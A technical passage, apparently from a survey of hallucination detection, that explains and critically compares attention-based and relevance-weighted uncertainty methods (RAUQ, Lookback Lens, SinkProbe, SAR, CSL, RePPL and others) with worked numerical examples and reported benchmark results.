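These confidences are not probabilities, and the formula lowers them as an answer gets longer. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 and the attention weight is always 0.7, the uncertainty score is 0.25 for three tokens and 0.58 for ten, and it approaches 0.79 for long answers. A threshold set on short answers may therefore flag long ones that are equally sound, so RAUQ should also be compared with a token-count baseline.

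Vazhentsev and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ for base models and $\alpha = 0.9$ for instruction-tuned ones. At 0.9, attention has little influence, and the drop in the example would raise the score only from 0.29 to 0.32. For instruction-tuned models, they also replaced the token's probability with $\ln V - H$, which measures how concentrated the whole next-token distribution is. Here $V$ is the vocabulary size and $H$ is the distribution's entropy. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this measure ranges from 0 to 11.5, so the two versions of RAUQ need different thresholds.

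RAUQ uses the size of the attention weight at each token, not the drop that the falcon example illustrates. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried three versions that do measure change, for instance by subtracting the average of the previous five weights, but none performed better on average than the original. Frequency-aware attention measures change more generally, by separating slow from rapid variation in attention weights.

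### How much attention adds to token probability

The tests of RAUQ cover 12 datasets (seven for question answering, three for summarization and two for translation) and nine open models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters. The main comparison uses four base models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. Averaged over these models and the three tasks, RAUQ's PRR was 0.384, compared with 0.357 for perplexity and 0.318 for the probability of the whole answer. No method that draws further samples averaged more than 0.294.

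RAUQ came first in ten of the twelve pairings of a model and a task, all except summaries by Qwen-2.5 7B and Falcon-3 10B. Its lead on questions answered by Qwen-2.5 7B was less than 0.01, although Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the lead on questions as sizable for every model. RAUQ with $\alpha = 1$ is the perplexity score, so RAUQ's average lead of 0.027 over perplexity is a fair estimate of what attention and carrying doubt forward add together. That is a useful gain for almost no extra computation, but most of RAUQ's performance comes from token probability.

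A test of RAUQ's components points the same way. It starts from an older method, the Attention Score, which Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, proposed as one of several ways to check a single answer. For each head, it averages the logarithm of every token's attention to itself, over both the prompt and the answer:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln A_{j,j}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $A_{j,j}$ is the attention weight from token $j$ to itself. The method then combines the heads of a layer.

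A small example is useful here and for the remaining methods. Suppose the prompt and the answer have two tokens each, and one head divides its attention like this:

| Current token | Token 1 (prompt) | Token 2 (prompt) | Token 3 (answer) | Token 4 (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Attention Score is the average of the logarithms of the diagonal entries. Here the entries are 1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is −1.28. Vazhentsev and colleagues treat the score as a measure of confidence, so a low value indicates uncertainty. They added parts of RAUQ to the score one at a time and measured the mean PRR on the 12 datasets with Llama-3.1 8B.

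| Score | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.069 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens only | 0.101 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens only, with RAUQ's choice of heads | 0.144 |
| Full RAUQ | 0.413 |

Choosing heads helped on average. The largest gains were on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, where the PRR rose from −0.305 to −0.113, and on MMLU, where it rose from 0.232 to 0.414. On the SamSum dialogue summaries, it fell from 0.117 to −0.043. The largest improvement came from the last step, which added token probability and the carrying forward of uncertainty together, so the test can't separate their effects. It does show that attention weights without token probabilities were a poor detector on this model. Replacing the attention weights in RAUQ with scores from layer integrated gradients, another way of tracing influence between tokens, lowered the PRR by only 0.4% on average.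 RAUQ seems to need some measure of how strongly a token depends on the one before it, and attention is a readily available one.

The RAUQ paper describes $a_i$ both as the attention to token $i-1$ during the generation of token $i$ and as the attention from token $i$ to token $i-1$. These are different entries in the table, so anyone who reimplements RAUQ is safer checking the published code to see which one to use. While the model generates token 4, the current token is token 3, and its weight on itself is 0.3. The weight from token 4 to token 3 is 0.1, and the model computes it only after it has chosen token 4.

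The Attention Score did much better in its original tests. Sriramanan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to read the answers in FAVA-Annotation, where people had marked the hallucinations, and report an AUROC of 0.72. SelfCheckGPT's prompt version scored 0.50, but it also relied on Llama-2-7B to compare answers, which small models of that generation do poorly. The 0.72 comes from layer 21, and results varied considerably between layers. On RAGTruth, where answers should follow a supplied document, the Attention Score reached only 0.54 on Llama-2-7B's own answers.

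Summing across heads may be the Attention Score's main weakness. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested the score on six sets of questions and three models in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, and its AUROC was 0.49 to 0.59. When they kept each head's value separate and trained a logistic regression on all of them, the AUROC on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.532 to 0.842. This gain is the best argument for collecting the labels that the regression needs. The weights contained information about errors, but the sum lost most of it, presumably because a high value meant different things in different heads.

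### Lookback Lens: the supplied text or the model's own words

When a model has to answer from a document, the natural question is whether it is paying attention to that document. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured this with a *lookback ratio*. For each head and each step of generation, it compares the average weight on a token of the supplied context with the average weight on a token that the model has already written:

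$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

When token 4 is the current token in the example, the two context tokens have an average weight of (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4 and the two answer tokens have an average of 0.1. The ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The first token of an answer has no earlier answer tokens to average. *LEMON* (2026), which uses the method for comparison, sets the answer-token average to 0 in this case, so the ratio starts at 1.

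The ratio can be low even when most of the attention goes to the document, because the formula averages attention per token. Suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to a document of 200 tokens and 40% to the 20 tokens written so far. The averages are 0.003 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.13. Uniform attention always gives 0.5, whatever the lengths.

A high ratio doesn't prove that the model is using the document either. In the example, token 1 has most of the weight on the context. If token 1 is only a marker for the start of the text, the one real context token has a weight of 0.1, the same as each answer token. Without the marker, the ratio would be 0.5 instead of 0.8.

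Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a passage of the answer. A logistic regression then uses these averages, 1,024 for Llama-2-7B, to predict whether the passage is factual. To train it, they had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages, and people agreed with it on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries.

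"Lookback Lens" tests two ways of dividing an answer. The first uses the hallucination labels to set the boundaries, so each passage is entirely hallucinated or entirely sound. The second uses windows of eight tokens, which may contain some of both. The windows are closer to actual use, because nobody knows in advance where a hallucination starts and ends. The table gives AUROCs for Lookback Lens and for a similar classifier that reads the hidden states of layer 28.

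| Trained on → tested on | Lookback Lens, labelled passages | Hidden states, labelled passages | Lookback Lens, windows | Hidden states, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

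Chuang and colleagues conclude that Lookback Lens consistently transfers better to a new task than a detector using hidden states. Their results on windows support this, but the hidden states did slightly better when the detector moved from summaries to questions with labelled passages. Performance on windows also drops when the task changes. Lookback Lens's AUROC of 0.66 is better than the hidden states' 0.58, but a user would still see many false alarms.

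The classifier's weights link factual passages to a high lookback ratio in some heads and a low one in others, so less attention to the document isn't always a bad sign. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads keep an answer faithful to the document and others keep it consistent with itself. When the classifier was trained on question answering and tested on summaries, the 100 most useful heads of the first kind, where a high ratio went with factual passages, gave an AUROC of 0.754. The 100 most useful heads where a low ratio did gave 0.744. Choosing the top 100 regardless of direction gave 0.828, close to the 0.853 with all the heads. Because the direction varies between heads, averaging the ratio over all of them and setting a threshold can't replace training on labelled examples.

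Chuang and colleagues estimate that the classifier needs 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples. They also tried reusing a classifier from Llama-2-7B on Llama-2-13B. The larger model has 1,600 heads rather than 1,024, so they ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger one's. This saves labelling but requires access to both models. The transferred classifier reached 0.735 when moving from questions to summaries, compared with 0.840 for one trained directly on the larger model.

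The detector can also guide the writing. At each step the model generates eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector picks the one it scores as most factual. On XSum, another set of news summaries, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. The method requires generating much more text than the user sees, and it can't help when all eight continuations are wrong.

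### Attention divergence: how far a head is from uniform

Where Lookback Lens asks which part of the text a head attends to, van Dijk measures only how concentrated its attention is. For a head that divides its weight over $T$ tokens in the shares $P$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform attention is

$$D = \sum_{x=1}^{T} P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{1/T} = \ln T - H(P)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the shares. Four equal shares give 0. The last row of the example, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.94 nats, so its divergence is 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45 nats. The row above it gives 0.20. The detector averages over the tokens of the answer, which makes this head's value 0.32. (RAUQ's measure for instruction-tuned models is the same formula, applied to the next-token probabilities instead of the attention weights.)

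Longer texts raise the divergence even if a head behaves the same way. A head that always puts half of its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly has a divergence of 1.61 nats over 100 tokens and 2.76 over 1,000. Van Dijk checked on TriviaQA that prompt and answer length alone couldn't explain the results. A product whose documents vary greatly in length would need the same check.

A logistic regression combines the values from all heads. Its penalty on large weights sets many of them to exactly zero, so the regression uses only a limited number of heads. The table shows its AUROCs for three instruction-tuned models, with training and test answers from the same set of questions.

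| Questions | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The TruthfulQA results are the least informative because Van Dijk used only 216 questions, all multiple-choice, which the model answered with a single letter. The labels for TriviaQA and HotpotQA came from string matching, which is error-prone.

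Van Dijk's comparisons with other methods are weaker evidence than the AUROCs themselves. For HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the paper lists 0.78 for attention divergence, 0.71 for TOHA (another attention-based method), 0.70 for both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, and 0.55 for perplexity. Van Dijk ran only attention divergence and copied the other results from the paper that introduced TOHA. The model and the collection of questions are the same, but differences in the sampled questions, prompts or labels could account for a gap of 0.07 or 0.08. SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and perplexity also did not learn from labelled answers.

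A second comparison, between the 0.906 on TruthfulQA and 0.829 for LapEigvals (Binkowski et al., 2025), has a clearer fault because the two scores come from different tasks. For the 0.906, the model chose a letter, whereas in the LapEigvals experiment the models wrote free answers that GPT-4o-mini judged. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which detector is better. The 0.829 also differs from the 0.787 in the LapEigvals paper's main results for the same model, perhaps because it comes from another temperature setting.

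It is hard to describe the attention patterns that lead the classifier to flag an answer as wrong. On average, attention was more concentrated in wrong answers than in right ones, mostly because of a few extreme values. But averaging a head's divergence over the answer worked better than taking its maximum, with an AUROC of 0.858 versus 0.795 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B. Removing the 50 most influential heads and retraining didn't lower performance, so many heads must carry overlapping information. No single head was useful in all three models, so each new model needs its own classifier.

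Some of the signal is present before the answer begins. On TriviaQA, attention within the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 for attention during the answer. As with a probe at the end of the question, the detector may partly be recognising hard questions.

Van Dijk also concludes that the signal is concentrated on names and numbers, because 73% of the words in the top 1% of divergence were names. But names made up 67% of all words in that analysis (961 of 1,445), and the top 1% is only about 15 words, so names were barely more common among the extreme values than chance would predict. Names also had a higher average divergence than ordinary words, which supports the claim better.

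### SinkProbe: attention that collects on a few tokens

Concentrated attention often goes to a token that means very little. An *attention sink* is a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, and it is often the marker at the start of the text. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called SinkProbe on this behaviour. The sink score of token $i$ in one head is the average attention that it receives from itself and all later tokens:

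$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A_{u,i}$$

The printed formula divides by $T-i$, which is zero for the last token. The version here divides by the number of terms in the sum.

In the example, a sink score is the average of a column. Token 1 scores (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7)/4 = 0.775, and the other three score 0.133, 0.2 and 0.1. SinkProbe sorts these scores, keeps the highest few from every head and passes them to a logistic regression. With two scores per head, this head would contribute 0.775 and 0.2. The classifier's input doesn't include which tokens the scores belong to.

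Binkowski and colleagues think that hallucination coincides with a shift from using the input broadly to relying on a compressed summary and on expectations from training. In their data, the strongest attention sink was almost always in the prompt and was usually the start marker. The weaker sinks were more often in the answer, particularly on GSM8K, and were mostly spaces, punctuation and formatting. Adding the second to fifth strongest sinks markedly improved detection, so the start marker isn't the only source of information.

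A large attention weight doesn't always affect the model's calculations much. A head multiplies each weight by another vector derived from the token, the *value vector*, and adds up the results. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing at that step. Binkowski and colleagues found that SinkProbe tended to rely on layers where the size of the heads' outputs differed between hallucinated and sound answers. They take this as a sign that the useful sinks have large value vectors, but note that the pattern doesn't hold in every layer and doesn't establish a cause.

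The conference's lay summary of the paper makes a stronger claim, that attention is distinctly disrupted right before a model hallucinates. The method can't show this because it averages over the whole text and gives one score per answer, which doesn't show when attention changed.

The tests cover seven question sets and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 labelled most of the answers. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. On TriviaQA, for example, it reached 0.835 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.878 with Mistral-Nemo. Binkowski and colleagues, unlike van Dijk, ran all the methods on the same answers, and they trained the same type of classifier for every method except the Attention Score.

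In 21 of SinkProbe's 23 wins, however, its lead over the next method was less than 2% of that method's AUROC, and it was often smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. Binkowski and colleagues also tried nine settings for how many scores to keep per head and reported the best, which favours SinkProbe over methods without such a setting. The results suggest that sink scores are a simple measurement that works about as well as more complicated ones, but not clearly better.

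Lookback Lens was among the close competitors, even on questions without a supplied document, with an AUROC between 0.743 and 0.816 on NQ-Open. The lookback ratio must therefore reflect something besides faithfulness to a source, perhaps the same sinks. The SinkProbe paper puts attention to the answer in the ratio's numerator, whereas Chuang and colleagues put attention to the context there, so a classifier trained on one version would give wrong results on the other.

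### Treating attention as a graph

Another group of methods treats each token as a point and each attention weight as a connection between two points. LapEigvals, from Binkowski and colleagues (2025), looks for bottlenecks in this graph. It uses the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Laplacian, which graph theorists use for the same purpose. Because a token can't attend to later ones, half of the matrix is empty and the eigenvalues are simply the entries on the diagonal:

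$$\lambda_i = s_i - A_{i,i}$$

Each value is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. In the example, the four values are −0.225, −0.067, −0.1 and 0. A logistic regression then uses the largest values from each head.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1, and subtracting that means its eigenvalue is never above 0. It therefore tends to end up near the bottom of the list, as it does here, however strong a sink it is, while SinkProbe puts it at the top. LapEigvals still reached an AUROC of 0.889 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, so a detector can do well without the most obvious sink. Using all the layers worked better than using the best single layer.

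TOHA, short for "Topology-based Hallucination detector", is meant for answers based on supplied documents. It turns each attention weight $A$ into a distance, $1 - A$, merges the whole prompt into a single point, and finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. The score is the total length of those links. In the example, token 3 connects to the prompt at a distance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and token 4 at 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, for a total of 0.7. A high total suggests that the answer is only loosely connected to the prompt.

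Both links run to token 1. If that token is a start marker, the answer looks well connected to the document when it isn't. Using only token 2 as the prompt would raise the total to 1.8. Binkowski and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that sinks are likely to appear among TOHA's links. In their tests, a classifier trained on TOHA's measurements came first in two of the 28 pairings and usually finished close to SinkProbe.

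### Getting the weights out of the model

Attention weights can be hard to obtain even when the model's own weights are on one's computer. Fast attention code avoids storing the full table of attention weights for each head, because the table grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a model with 1,024 heads, the tables hold about a billion numbers, or 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. At 10,000 tokens they would take 200 gigabytes. Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that running SinkProbe efficiently would require specialised code.

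None of the four main methods needs to keep the whole table. SinkProbe needs a running total for each column, Lookback Lens needs two averages per step, and attention divergence needs one number per step. RAUQ needs one weight per head and step, and only in the middle layers. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' test with Llama-3.1 8B on one H100 processor, RAUQ added 0.3% to the average answer time of about 1.2 seconds. Semantic entropy, which draws further samples, added 450%. A system that uses fast attention code would first have to be changed to return the weights, which may slow it down more than RAUQ's calculations do.

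## Weighting tokens by relevance or attention

In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is wrong. Perplexity averages over every token, so high probabilities for the first five words can hide a low probability for the sixth. Giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the claim can prevent this, and the methods differ mainly in how they identify those tokens.

### SAR: delete a token and measure the change

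*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (SAR; Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) finds the important tokens by deleting them one at a time. SAR uses only token probabilities and a separate, smaller model that measures how similar two texts are, so despite its name it doesn't use attention weights.

For each token $z_i$ of an answer $s$ to a prompt $x$, the similarity model compares the prompt and full answer with the prompt and the answer without that token. If $g$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, the token's relevance is

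$$R_i = 1 - g(x + s,\; x + s \setminus z_i)$$

Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights that sum to one, and the token-level score is the weighted average of the tokens' uncertainties:

$$w_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_n R_n}, \qquad \text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_i w_i \ln p_i$$

If every token were equally relevant, this would be the perplexity score.

Suppose a model answers "The capital city is Sydney" when asked about Australia and "That would surely be Paris" when asked about France. Each word counts as one token, and all the figures are invented. In each answer, deleting the city's name gives a relevance of 0.64 and deleting any other word gives 0.04. The five relevances add up to 0.80, and dividing each by this total gives the name a weight of 0.80 and each other word a weight of 0.05.

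| Australia | Probability | −ln p | France | Probability | −ln p | Equal weight | Relevance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | 0.11 | That | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| capital | 0.9 | 0.11 | would | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| city | 0.8 | 0.22 | surely | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.05 | be | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 1.20 | Paris | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

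With equal weights, the false answer scores 0.34 and the true one 0.72, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order because of the unusual wording about Paris. With relevance weights, the false answer scores 0.99 and the true one 0.22.

Duan and colleagues give a similar case from a real model. Asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, it answered "density of an object", and the word "of" had an extremely large uncertainty. They also measured the pattern on CoQA with OPT-13B, an open model from 2022. Most tokens had low relevance, and together they accounted for most of the uncertainty. Their total was high partly because there were so many of them, since the team added up the uncertainty at each level of relevance instead of averaging it.

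### The sentence-level version

SAR also compares whole samples. If $p_j$ is the probability of sample $j$ and $g_{jk}$ its similarity to sample $k$, the sample's uncertainty is

$$E_j = -\ln\left(p_j + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k \ne j} g_{jk}\, p_k\right)$$

and the score is the average over all samples. A sample that resembles other probable samples therefore counts as less uncertain. Take three samples with a probability of 0.1 each, and set $t$ to 1. If all three are 0.9 similar to one another, the score is 1.27. If one of them is only 0.2 similar to the other two, it rises to 1.70.

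Duan and colleagues set $t$ to 0.001, which multiplies the contribution of the other samples by 1,000. A sample's own probability then hardly matters, and the method becomes a consistency check that gives probable samples more influence. Unlike semantic entropy, it doesn't need to group answers. For answers averaging more than 20 tokens, the team judged about 37% of the entailment decisions used for that grouping to be undesirable.

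Full SAR combines both levels by replacing each $p_j$ with $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}}$, which is 0.37 for the Sydney answer and 0.80 for the Paris one. (The printed formula for this step uses the index $j$ in the sum where the sentence-level formula has $k$. The sentence-level formula is the one to follow.)

### How much the weights add

The table gives average AUROCs from two of Duan and colleagues' tests. The first covers four instruction-tuned models with 13 to 33 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The second covers OPT and LLaMA models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on CoQA and TriviaQA.

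| Score | Instruction-tuned models | OPT and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.675 | 0.643 |
| Equal token weights | 0.644 | 0.712 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| SAR, token level only | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| SAR, sentence level only | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| Full SAR | 0.724 | 0.742 |

Relevance weights alone add only 0.003 to the better of the first two rows in each column. Nearly all of SAR's lead on the instruction-tuned models comes from comparing samples, and adding token weights to that comparison lowers the average slightly.

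In the second column, adding token weights to the sentence-level version raises the AUROC by 0.046, but this gain may come from correcting for answer length rather than from relevance, because the weights sum to one. Length correction alone explains the 0.069 gap between the first two rows. A sentence-level version with equal token weights would separate the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include one. Any effect of length is also harder to interpret because the labels come from ROUGE-L, with a cut-off of 0.5 in the first test and 0.3 in the second.

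SAR's performance also depends on the similarity model it uses. With OPT-13B on CoQA, its AUROC was 0.753 with the team's preferred similarity model and 0.740 to 0.741 with two smaller alternatives, compared with 0.725 for semantic entropy.

SAR is also slow. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that with Llama-3.1 8B, it raised the average time per answer from 1.16 to 10.71 seconds. That is 820% more, and nearly twice the increase from semantic entropy. Besides the extra samples, SAR needs a similarity comparison for every token, so five samples of 20 tokens take 100 comparisons. Duan and colleagues call SAR efficient because with two samples it beat semantic entropy with five, and took 2.6 seconds instead of 6.8. But they timed only the sentence-level version, which skips the token deletions.

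### Weights from the model's own attention

Taking the weights from the model's own attention avoids the deletions. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, give the finished answer back to the model with the question and ask whether the answer is correct. Their method, CSL, ignores the reply. It takes the attention $a_i$ from the last token of this new prompt to each token of the answer, and uses it to weight the original log-probabilities:

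$$\text{CSL} = \sum_i \frac{a_i}{\sum_n a_n}\ln p_i$$

This is a confidence score, so its negative serves as the hallucination score.

The question affects how much weight each token gets. Lin and colleagues paired three questions with the same answer, about Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landing on the Moon on July 20, 1969. Asking when the event happened increased attention to the date, and asking who took part increased attention to the names.

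Many attention heads are of little use for weighting tokens, so CSL tests each one on 1,000 labelled questions, keeps the ten whose weights give the highest AUROC and averages their attention. It therefore needs labels, unlike SAR, but it doesn't train a classifier.

The next table shows AUROCs averaged across Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Two language models judged the answers, and their joint verdict matched human judgment on 92% to 98% of a sample, depending on the question set.

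| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.886 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Equal token weights | 0.882 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| TokenSAR | 0.882 | 0.720 | 0.730 |
| CSL | 0.901 | 0.728 | 0.761 |

TokenSAR again gains less than 0.01 over equal weights. CSL gains 0.01 to 0.04, but some of this depends on having labels for the same task. When the attention heads were chosen on CoQA, its gain fell from 0.040 to 0.015 on Natural Questions and from 0.019 to 0.009 on TriviaQA. The comparison also doesn't include a probe, the natural alternative for anyone with 1,000 labelled answers and access to the model's internals.

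Without labels, CSL can average all the heads, which still beat equal weights in Lin and colleagues' tests. This result depended on the prompt that asks about correctness. When they instead used the attention that followed the answer during ordinary generation, averaging all heads did worse than equal weights.

CSL can also replace the sequence probabilities used to compute semantic entropy. On Natural Questions, this raised the average AUROC from 0.759 to 0.782, though semantic entropy still requires further samples.

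### Focus and RePPL

Focus, a 2023 method by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (not the team behind SAC3), uses attention to pass uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones that attend to them, much as RAUQ does. It bases its importance weights on the words themselves rather than on attention. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), Focus gives more weight to meaningful or rare tokens, based on properties such as entity type, and then averages the adjusted scores.

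The evidence for these word-based weights is mixed. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' main comparison, Focus had a mean PRR of 0.317. A simplified version without the entity types, rare-word weights and second model reached 0.326. Neither matched the perplexity score's 0.357. *HalluEntity* (2025), a benchmark for finding hallucinated entities within an answer, reports that Focus improved both when it filtered by word type and when it passed uncertainty on to later words. Word types may help locate an error without helping to rank whole answers.

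*RePPL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws ten samples and measures how much the attention to each token of the prompt varies between them, rather than weighting the answer's tokens by attention. Suppose "Australia" receives an average attention of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.06 in three samples. The standard deviation is 0.033 and the mean 0.06, so the variation $r$ is 0.54. RePPL converts this to a confidence of $1/(1+r)$, or 0.65, and averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the prompt's tokens. It then adds a small constant and multiplies the result by a version of the perplexity score that divides by the average length of the samples instead of the length of the answer.

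On four question sets and three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, RePPL had an average AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.795 for EigenScore and 0.757 for the perplexity score. For Qwen2.5-7B, including the variation in attention raised the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.835 on CoQA, where the prompt contains a passage, but only from 0.841 to 0.846 on TriviaQA. An answer is labelled as hallucinated if the similarity between its vector and the reference answer's is below 0.9, so a correct answer in different words may be labelled as hallucinated.

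RePPL needs no labels, but it needs white-box access. SAPLMA did better when Huang and colleagues trained it on the same question sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA reached 0.882 and RePPL reached 0.828 with ROUGE labels and the four sets merged.

### When the weights don't help

Reweighting can't give a high uncertainty score to an answer whose tokens all have high probabilities, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.3, the false answer scores 0.11 with equal weights and 0.07 with relevance weights. The extra weight lowers the score because the wrong word now has one of the highest probabilities in the sentence, and the false answer looks safer than the true one about Paris.

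Such cases are common enough to limit any method based on token probabilities. *HalluEntity* tested five uncertainty-based detectors and found that they flag too much because token probabilities don't separate hallucinated content from the rest well. RAUQ has the same weakness. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined the false TruthfulQA answers that RAUQ had scored low and found that most were common misbeliefs.

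RePPL can catch some confident errors because its other factor doesn't depend on the answer's token probabilities. When asked who owns the company Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct confidently named "Jascha Stoever", and RePPL flagged the answer. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly detects hallucinations that come with uncertainty.

SAR can also give too much weight to the wrong word. If someone asks what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969, and the answer repeats the date, SAR may weight the date heavily because deleting it changes the sentence's meaning, even though the question already supplied it. Lin and colleagues criticise SAR for ignoring the question, which is true of the version they tested, but Duan and colleagues' formula includes the prompt in both of the texts being compared. Even with the prompt included, a general similarity model measures how much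 deleting a word changes the text, not whether that word answers the question.

Lin and colleagues also point out that many tokens are only parts of words, so deleting one leaves a non-word that may confuse the comparison model. If an answer names Sydney twice, deleting either mention changes little, so both may get low weights. Attention isn't a reliable guide to importance either, since the heads CSL selects sometimes miss words that a person would consider important.

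Weights that sum to one can also make a single error hard to detect in a long answer. If 20 names share the weight equally, an invented one contributes only a twentieth of the score. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* avoids this by using a trained probe to score each entity separately, taking the highest score among the entity's tokens.

Reweighting is most useful when a wordy answer makes one claim and the model was uncertain about the words that decide it. Asking for a short answer is often a simpler way to get the same benefit. Huang and colleagues instructed their models to give only the necessary information and avoid full sentences. An answer of just "Sydney" has no other words to dilute the measured uncertainty. When the product needs full sentences, extracting the exact answer and scoring only its tokens takes less compute than SAR. Both methods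 should be compared against equal weighting on the validation answers.

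## Where attention signals fail

Attention weights show how a model processed a text, so a falsehood that the model has learnt well may produce the same attention pattern as a fact.

### Confident errors

Vazhentsev and colleagues examined errors in their own method, RAUQ, by reading the 20 TruthfulQA answers from Llama-3.1 8B with the highest uncertainty scores and the 20 with the lowest. Nineteen of the 20 highest-scoring answers were wrong, so a high score usually indicated an error. But ten of the 20 lowest-scoring answers were also wrong, and most of those ten were common misbeliefs. Ten errors are a small sample. TruthfulQA also consists of questions that invite misconceptions, so misbeliefs probably make up a smaller share of the missed errors elsewhere.

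RAUQ's results on all of TruthfulQA support the same conclusion. The table gives PRR, where 0 means no better than withholding answers at random. Semantic density is a sampling method that scores an answer by how close the samples are to it in meaning.

| Model | RAUQ | Perplexity | Semantic density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.364 | 0.377 | 0.302 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.020 | 0.156 | 0.285 |
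| Gemma-2 9B | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.357 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.110 | 0.209 | 0.272 |

On questions about misconceptions, RAUQ beat perplexity on only one of the four models, Gemma, although it beat perplexity on average over all 12 datasets. Adding attention therefore hurt detection more than it helped on these questions. Semantic density did better than RAUQ on three of the four models, so at least some of these errors must vary between samples.

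RAUQ can detect some misbeliefs. In one of the paper's illustrations, Llama answers that fortune cookies come from Japan, while the reference answer is San Francisco or an unknown place. One head's attention to the preceding token drops at "Japan". Vazhentsev and colleagues chose their illustrations, though, so they don't show how often the drop occurs.

### How little attention counts in instruction-tuned models

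In RAUQ, the confidence in a token is $c_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$, where $s_i$ is the model's confidence in that token alone and $a_i$ is the attention weight. Since $a_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the result can't leave the range from $\alpha s_i$ to $\alpha s_i + (1-\alpha)c_{i-1}$. If the previous token's confidence equals $s_i$, the top of the range is $s_i$ itself. The most that attention can then change the token's contribution to the score, before averaging over the answer, is

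$$\ln\frac{s_i}{\alpha s_i} = \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

This limit is 1.61 at the weight of 0.2 used for base models and 0.11 at the weight of 0.9 used for instruction-tuned ones. Attention can matter more when $s_i$ is far below the previous confidence. If $s_i$ is a tenth of it, the limit rises from 0.11 to 0.75. But the token's own low confidence then already marks it as doubtful, and strong attention to the preceding token only makes it look safer.

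At a weight of 1, the method uses only the token-confidence score, without attention. For base models, this is the perplexity score. For instruction-tuned models, where $s_i$ comes from the entropy of the next-token distribution, it is closely related to *mean token entropy*, the average of those entropies over the answer.

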